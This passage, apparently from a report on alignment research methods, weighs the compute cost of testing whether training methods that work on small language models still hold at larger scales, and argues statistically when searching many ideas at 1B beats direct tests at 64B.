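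Li used LoRA at 7B and did no online training above 1.5B, citing hardware limits. But the study lists eight 80 GB H100s and uses software that can split a model across them. By this arithmetic, full fine-tuning at 7B and online training above 1.5B should both have fitted in memory. The limit may have been the decision to give each ordinary run a single GPU, or the time available.

A scaling check also needs a model family with enough sizes. Pythia has ten, but its models are weak by current standards. Qwen2.5 has seven, from 0.5B to 72B, and is much more capable. Howe and colleagues estimate that its 0.5B model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so the smallest model may differ from the others in more than size. Qwen3, released in 2025, has six conventional models from 0.6B to 32B. Replacing the budget's invented sizes with Qwen2.5's 1.5B, 3B, 14B and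 72B models would raise the total cost only slightly, to about $2,260.

Later checks take less work when methods share code. In Li's software, 51 algorithms use the same code for loading models, preparing data and training, so adding another mostly means writing its loss function. But a mistake in the shared code affects every method at once, as the seed bug did.

Hosted services remove the work of running many GPUs. Thinking Machines launched one in October 2025 called Tinker, which trains open models with LoRA while the user controls the data and the loss. A service that offers only a fixed list of training methods can't be used to test a new one. Grants can cover the cost of computing. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives academics computing time, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offered cloud credits along with funding.

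### Who can run which check

| Check | Approximate cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that use fixed data, up to 7B | Hundreds of dollars | One researcher |
| The same methods up to about 70B, with tuning | Several thousand dollars | A university group, perhaps with a grant |
| Reinforcement-learning recipes at 8B, in long runs | $59,000 for each 16,000-hour run | A large company or a well-funded institute |
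| Training methods on an unreleased or production model | Not published | Its developer |

Khatri and colleagues say that reliance on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", and the third row shows why. Money wouldn't help with the last row, because the obstacle there is access. When Wen and colleagues tried an agent-designed method on Claude Sonnet 4, they needed the model's weights and Anthropic's production training system and comparison data. The GPT-4 experiments on weak supervision and the search on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint also depended on models that outsiders could not train freely.

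Outsiders can still include commercial models in checks that don't change the weights. Debate, consultancy and prompt-based defences against jailbreaks require only sending messages and reading replies, so researchers can vary the judge or the defended model by paying for ordinary use. A developer could also train its own model with each of the two or three best methods from a small-scale search and publish their ranking without releasing the weights.

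### A check or more ideas

The $1,600 for the 64B runs could instead pay for testing more methods at 1B. Five runs of a new method at that size cost $6.25, and Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour. If each idea took one agent-hour, it would cost about $28.25 including the runs, so $1,600 would pay for about 56 ideas.

Suppose the true quality of methods follows a bell curve at both sizes, and r is the correlation between a method's quality at 1B and at 64B. Ignoring noise, the best of 56 methods at 1B is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean at that size, and 2.3r above it at 64B. The best of four methods tested directly at 64B is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 56 methods at 1B therefore finds a better method for 64B, on average, if r is above about 0.45.

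For pretraining data, small models rank about 80% of pairs correctly, which implies a correlation, r, of about 0.8 under the same bell-curve assumption. The budget there would be better spent on more ideas. Nobody has measured r for a broad set of alignment methods, and it may differ between methods such as preference training and jailbreak defences. Estimating it requires scaling checks, and one good estimate would help everyone who works with small models of the same kind. A single team has less reason to fund one, because most of the benefit goes to others.

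A team could also split its budget, spending half on testing about 28 ideas at 1B and half on running the best two at 64B with five seeds each. This would keep most of the benefit of the search, since the best of 28 ideas is still about 2.0 standard deviations above average. It would also show whether the leader at 1B was still ahead at 64B.

Some checks are cheap enough that the trade-off hardly matters. Rerunning Li's five fixed-data methods at 7B with three working seeds each would take about 87 GPU-hours, or $260. Adding SGRPO, which ranked first at 1.5B, with three seeds would cost about $600 more if it still took twelve times as many GPU-hours as SFT.
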